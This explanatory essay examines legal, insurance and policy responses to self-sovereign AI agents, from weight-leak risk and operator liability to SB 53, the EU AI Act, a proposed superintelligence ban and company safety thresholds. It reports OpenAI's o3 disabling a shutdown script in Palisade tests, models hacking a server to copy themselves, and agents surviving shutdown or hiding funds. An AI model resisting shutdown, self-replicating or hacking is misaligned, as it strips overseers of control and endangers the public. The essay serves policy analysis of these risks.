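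A rare belief matters more if one person can act on it alone. Training a new model takes hundreds of people and a great deal of money, so a successionist on the team would have to persuade colleagues or hide the purpose of the work. Leaking a model's weights might take only one person. Suppose 5% of a laboratory's 3,000 employees would accept humanity's replacement. If each of those 150 people had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being willing and able to leak the weights for that reason, the chance of at least one leak would be about 14%. If only 1% of the staff held the view, the chance would be about 3%. The laboratory could reduce that risk without finding out what anybody believes, by making sure that no employee can copy the weights alone.

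## Whether law and company rules deter release

A court can hold an operator responsible for a release without knowing what the operator believes. No legal system treats AI software as a legal person, so anyone harmed by an agent has to bring a claim against the people who developed, deployed or operated it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* mentions a 2025 Florida case in which a federal judge let a product liability claim go ahead against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide.

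Losing control of a program doesn't end its creator's responsibility either. In November 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself across the early internet and slowed or crashed thousands of computers. A jury convicted him even though he hadn't meant to do damage and couldn't stop the program once it was loose. The appeals court held that prosecutors had to show only that he intended to access the computers without permission, not that he intended to harm them. The same law could apply to someone who released an agent to hack into new machines, but it wouldn't obviously apply to Hugh, whose map-selling agent pays to rent its second server.

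If only the person who controls an agent were liable for it, an operator could escape liability by throwing away the password. A better rule would make operators liable for releasing the agent, since nothing they did afterwards could change the fact that they had released it.

### Finding the operator and proving the cause

Anyone harmed by an agent has to find out who started it. This is easy when the operator has announced the agent on X, as Wen did with Automaton. But an operator can also fund a wallet anonymously and may never be identified, just as nobody has established who invented Bitcoin. Tracing the operator gets harder over time, because hosting companies delete old records and later generations of an agent may have used different accounts from the original. Public blockchain records help, but they identify a wallet rather than a person.

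Proving that the release caused the harm can be just as hard. Suppose that ten years after its release, Hugh's agent sells a forged map for $2 million. By then it has rewritten its sales methods many times, the AI company has replaced the model it runs on, and a dishonest dealer has been feeding it false histories of old maps. The buyer can show that the agent would never have sold the map if Hugh hadn't released it, but will usually also have to show that Hugh was careless and could have foreseen this kind of loss. Hugh's lawyers will blame the AI company and the dealer. *Self-Sovereign Agent* predicts that such disputes will get harder as agents change their strategies and produce offspring, because their behaviour may end up nothing like the original design.

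What Hugh knew at the start would count against him. If he saw the agent rent a spare server in a trial run, he can't easily claim that nobody could have expected it to survive a shutdown. This gives operators a reason to skip trials. Courts can reduce the problem by asking what an operator should have known. Legislators could also impose strict liability, as many places do for blasting and for keeping wild animals, so that the operator pays even if nobody proves carelessness. The buyer would still have to prove that Hugh's agent sold the map.

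### When the operator can't pay

Victims who win in court may still recover very little, because a court can't collect more than the operator has. Suppose an operator who owns $1 million expects to earn $20,000 by releasing an agent that has a 1% chance of doing $1 billion of harm to other people. On average the release does $10 million of harm, 500 times the profit. But the operator can lose at most $1 million, so the expected loss is 1% of that, or $10,000, and the release still looks profitable.

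| The operator's position | Expected cost of the release to the operator |
|---|---|
| Can pay for all the harm | $10 million |
| Can lose only $1 million | $10,000 |
| Can lose only $1 million, and victims have a 50% chance of finding the operator and then a 50% chance of winning | $2,500 |
| Must first buy insurance that covers $100 million of harm | About $1 million |

The same limit discourages precautions. Suppose the operator could spend $50,000 to give a hosting company a reliable way to stop the agent, which would halve the risk. This would save other people $5 million on average but save the operator only $5,000, so a selfish operator wouldn't take the precaution. Raising the possible harm from $1 billion to $10 billion wouldn't change the decision, because the operator would still have only $1 million to lose.

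Compulsory insurance would change the operator's calculation. An insurer covering the first $100 million of harm would have to charge at least $1 million to break even, far more than the agent could earn. The operator would have to abandon the release or make the agent safer to get a lower premium. But insurers have almost no past cases to estimate the risk from, and an operator who ignores the requirement pays nothing unless caught.

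Victims could also sue someone richer than the operator. *Self-Sovereign Agent* proposes keeping some liability for anyone who materially helps with a deployment or profits from it, especially if they left out legally required safeguards. A large hosting company would then have good reason to ask who can stop the agents on its servers. But it is hard to decide how far this liability should extend. If every supplier had to pay for everything its customers' agents did, hosts would turn away harmless agents and developers might stop publishing model weights.

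If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to sue for damages. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial remedy: courts would impose extra damages when an AI does limited harm in a way that could easily have been far worse. A wealthy company would then have to take the larger risk seriously before a catastrophe happened. The extra damages would make little difference to an operator that an ordinary claim would already bankrupt.

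### Making the agent a defendant

If the operator is dead or can't be found, victims might still be able to find the agent's money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* considers giving agents a limited legal personality for this reason. The proposal doesn't depend on whether an agent feels anything, since a company is already a legal person that can own property and be sued without having a mind or human rights. An agent with the same status could face claims, fines and court orders, and the law could require it to carry insurance or deposit money in advance.

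The objection to holding an AI agent itself liable is that its developer could hide behind it. Suppose an agent has passed $900,000 of profit to its developer and kept $50,000 when it does $1 million of damage. If the agent is the only defendant, the victims recover only $50,000 and the developer keeps the profit. People already misuse companies with few assets in this way, and an agent that nobody admits to running would make it easier.

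The paper proposes letting courts freeze or seize the agent's funds while keeping its makers and backers liable. This removes most of their protection from liability, but it also means that legal personality adds little when a solvent operator is available to sue. Legal personality is most useful when the operator has vanished and the agent is rich. Even then, a court needs someone who can carry out its orders. For example, the company that issues a stablecoin can freeze it, but nobody can freeze bitcoin in a wallet whose only key is inside a sealed chip.

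Fines might influence an agent more than the builders in Hu and colleagues' study expected, because an agent that planned well would have reason to protect its balance. But it would have just as much reason to hide its money. A foundation with human custodians, such as Ayrey's for Truth Terminal, may work better because a court can order the custodians to act.

### What the AI laws cover

Laws against fraud, theft and hacking apply to anyone who uses an agent to commit these crimes. Newer AI laws mostly regulate the companies that train the largest models.

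California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The strictest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A hobbyist who downloads an open model meets neither test. Adjusting someone else's model wouldn't make the hobbyist a frontier developer either, because the definition depends on how much computing power the hobbyist has used or intends to use.

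The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" and contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. It isn't clear that an agent has evaded control if its user deliberately let it go. The definition would still cover a cyberattack or theft that the agent carried out without meaningful human oversight. In both cases, though, the duty to assess the risk falls on the company that trained the model, not the operator.

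SB 53 does more to address leaks, because it requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company. This applies directly to the risk that an employee might publish a model out of conviction. The legislature also acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and need further laws. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027, but redefining "developer" wouldn't by itself cover people who only run models.

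New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day, but Hugh would be too small for it to apply. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* described the 2025 draft as applying only to large developers of frontier models. The version about to take effect sets the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 will also require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), but Hugh would be too small for that law as well.

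The European Union's AI Act comes a little closer to covering Hugh. As adopted in 2024, it lists models that copy themselves among the possible systemic risks of general-purpose AI, but it makes the models' providers responsible for managing those risks. It exempts people from the duties of deployers if their use of AI is purely personal and non-professional. Hugh runs a business, so he couldn't rely on that exemption, and if he built the agent himself, he might have to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI. He could meet that requirement with a notice on the website and still make the agent impossible to stop.

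### The proposed ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would reach much further. According to Reason's critical opinion piece *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" characteristics. These include being able to automate AI research and being able to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence.

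In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of their bill, Sanders and Casar give "subverting shutdown commands" as an example of a dangerous capability whose removal a new federal department would supervise. The press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* repeats the example. Neither description mentions self-replication. A prosecutor might argue that copying itself helps an AI become superintelligent, but the ability to resist shutdown is a more direct basis for a case against someone who releases a self-preserving agent.

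Unlike the state laws, the bill could punish a hobbyist. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide) reports that individuals who recklessly break the law face penalties of up to 20 years in prison, even if they have no connection to a company. Prison deters people whom damages don't, because the threat of prison doesn't depend on how much money they have.

But the ban may cover far too many people. Reason objects that it punishes systems for what they could do rather than for any harm they have done, and that by the sponsors' own account today's models already have some of the forbidden traits. Some models can also resist shutdown. OpenAI's o3 disabled a shutdown script in most of Palisade's runs. If resisting shutdown counted as a forbidden capability, possessing a model like o3 would be illegal even for someone who used it to check spelling. A narrower offence could target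 people who knowingly start an agent after removing every means of stopping it. That would leave ordinary users alone and address what makes a deliberate release dangerous.

The bill is still in committee. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, notes that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January. Its chances are therefore better than in September, but President Trump has resisted broad federal oversight of AI and could veto it.

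Two milder proposals include provisions on self-replication, but neither provision would forbid anyone to release a self-replicating agent. Rep. Sherman's *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* would fund research into detecting and preventing self-preservation and self-replication in AI. A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, would have a federal testing programme report on self-replication to Congress, according to the text on congress.wiki.

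### What the companies check

Before any harm occurs, AI companies can withhold a model or train it to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish frameworks that tie safeguards to what a model can do, and both used to treat autonomous replication as a more serious warning sign than they do now.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* traces how company rules on autonomous replication changed up to May 2026. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally made replication a trigger for ASL-3, a stricter set of security and deployment safeguards. In 2024 the company downgraded it to a "checkpoint" that didn't by itself require those safeguards, and in 2026 it removed replication from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI moved replication from the risks it tracks to a research category, so a model's ability to replicate no longer determines whether OpenAI can release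 it. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI has since added a review before each model moves from research to staff use and then to the public. That review could consider replication even without a separate threshold for it.

The companies relaxed these rules while their models were getting better at the task. In the same paper, Palisade's researchers told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of an open model there. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. There is still a reasonable case for dropping the threshold, since copying software isn't harmful in itself and Claude can't copy its own weights without first stealing them from Anthropic. But the experiment shows that an operator can use a company's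 model to install somebody else's, which a threshold for self-copying alone would not cover.

Refusals gave some protection. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and copied itself in 12, or about 15%. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an operator who tried ten times would have a 79% chance of at least one success, although OpenAI might notice and close the account first. No company can cut off a person who runs an open model at home. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, which needs a single data-centre processor, copied itself in 16 of the 48 runs in which it didn't refuse. Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules cover only their own releases, so they couldn't have prevented those copies however strict they were.

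### Operators who don't fear a lawsuit

Judging by the record so far, liability has a better chance of deterring releases than *Self-Sovereign Agent* suggests. The people behind Truth Terminal, Spore.fun and Automaton all used their own names and had reputations, businesses or investors to protect. A credible threat of being sued would probably have influenced them, and might well have led them to keep an off switch, which most of them did in some form anyway.

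The threat of a lawsuit won't deter Hugh in his old age, because he has no heirs and expects to be dead by the time anyone sues. A committed successionist who thinks an AI civilisation is worth the end of humanity won't be deterred by a fine either, and might accept prison. Anonymous operators may fear punishment as much as anyone but think they will never face it.

Suppose 1,000 people are considering a release. Of these, 950 would respond to liability, and each of their agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster. The other 50 are anonymous or ideological, take fewer precautions, and each run a one-in-a-hundred risk. If everyone goes ahead, the chance of at least one disaster is about 77%. A law that deterred all 950 would cut it to about 39%. Harsher damages couldn't reduce the risk any further, because everyone who cares about damages would already have stopped.

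To reach the other 50, governments would have to make releases harder. *Self-Sovereign Agent* suggests watching for unusual patterns of automated server purchases, adding costs for accounts with no human behind them, and checking for a human before sensitive transactions. These measures don't require knowing who the operator is or what they want, though they would also inconvenience people with harmless agents. The paper concedes that agents could move to hosts and countries with looser rules, and concludes that such controls affect how common self-sovereign agents are rather than whether they exist. Still, each host that refuses an agent makes it harder for the agent to make new copies faster than existing ones are shut down.
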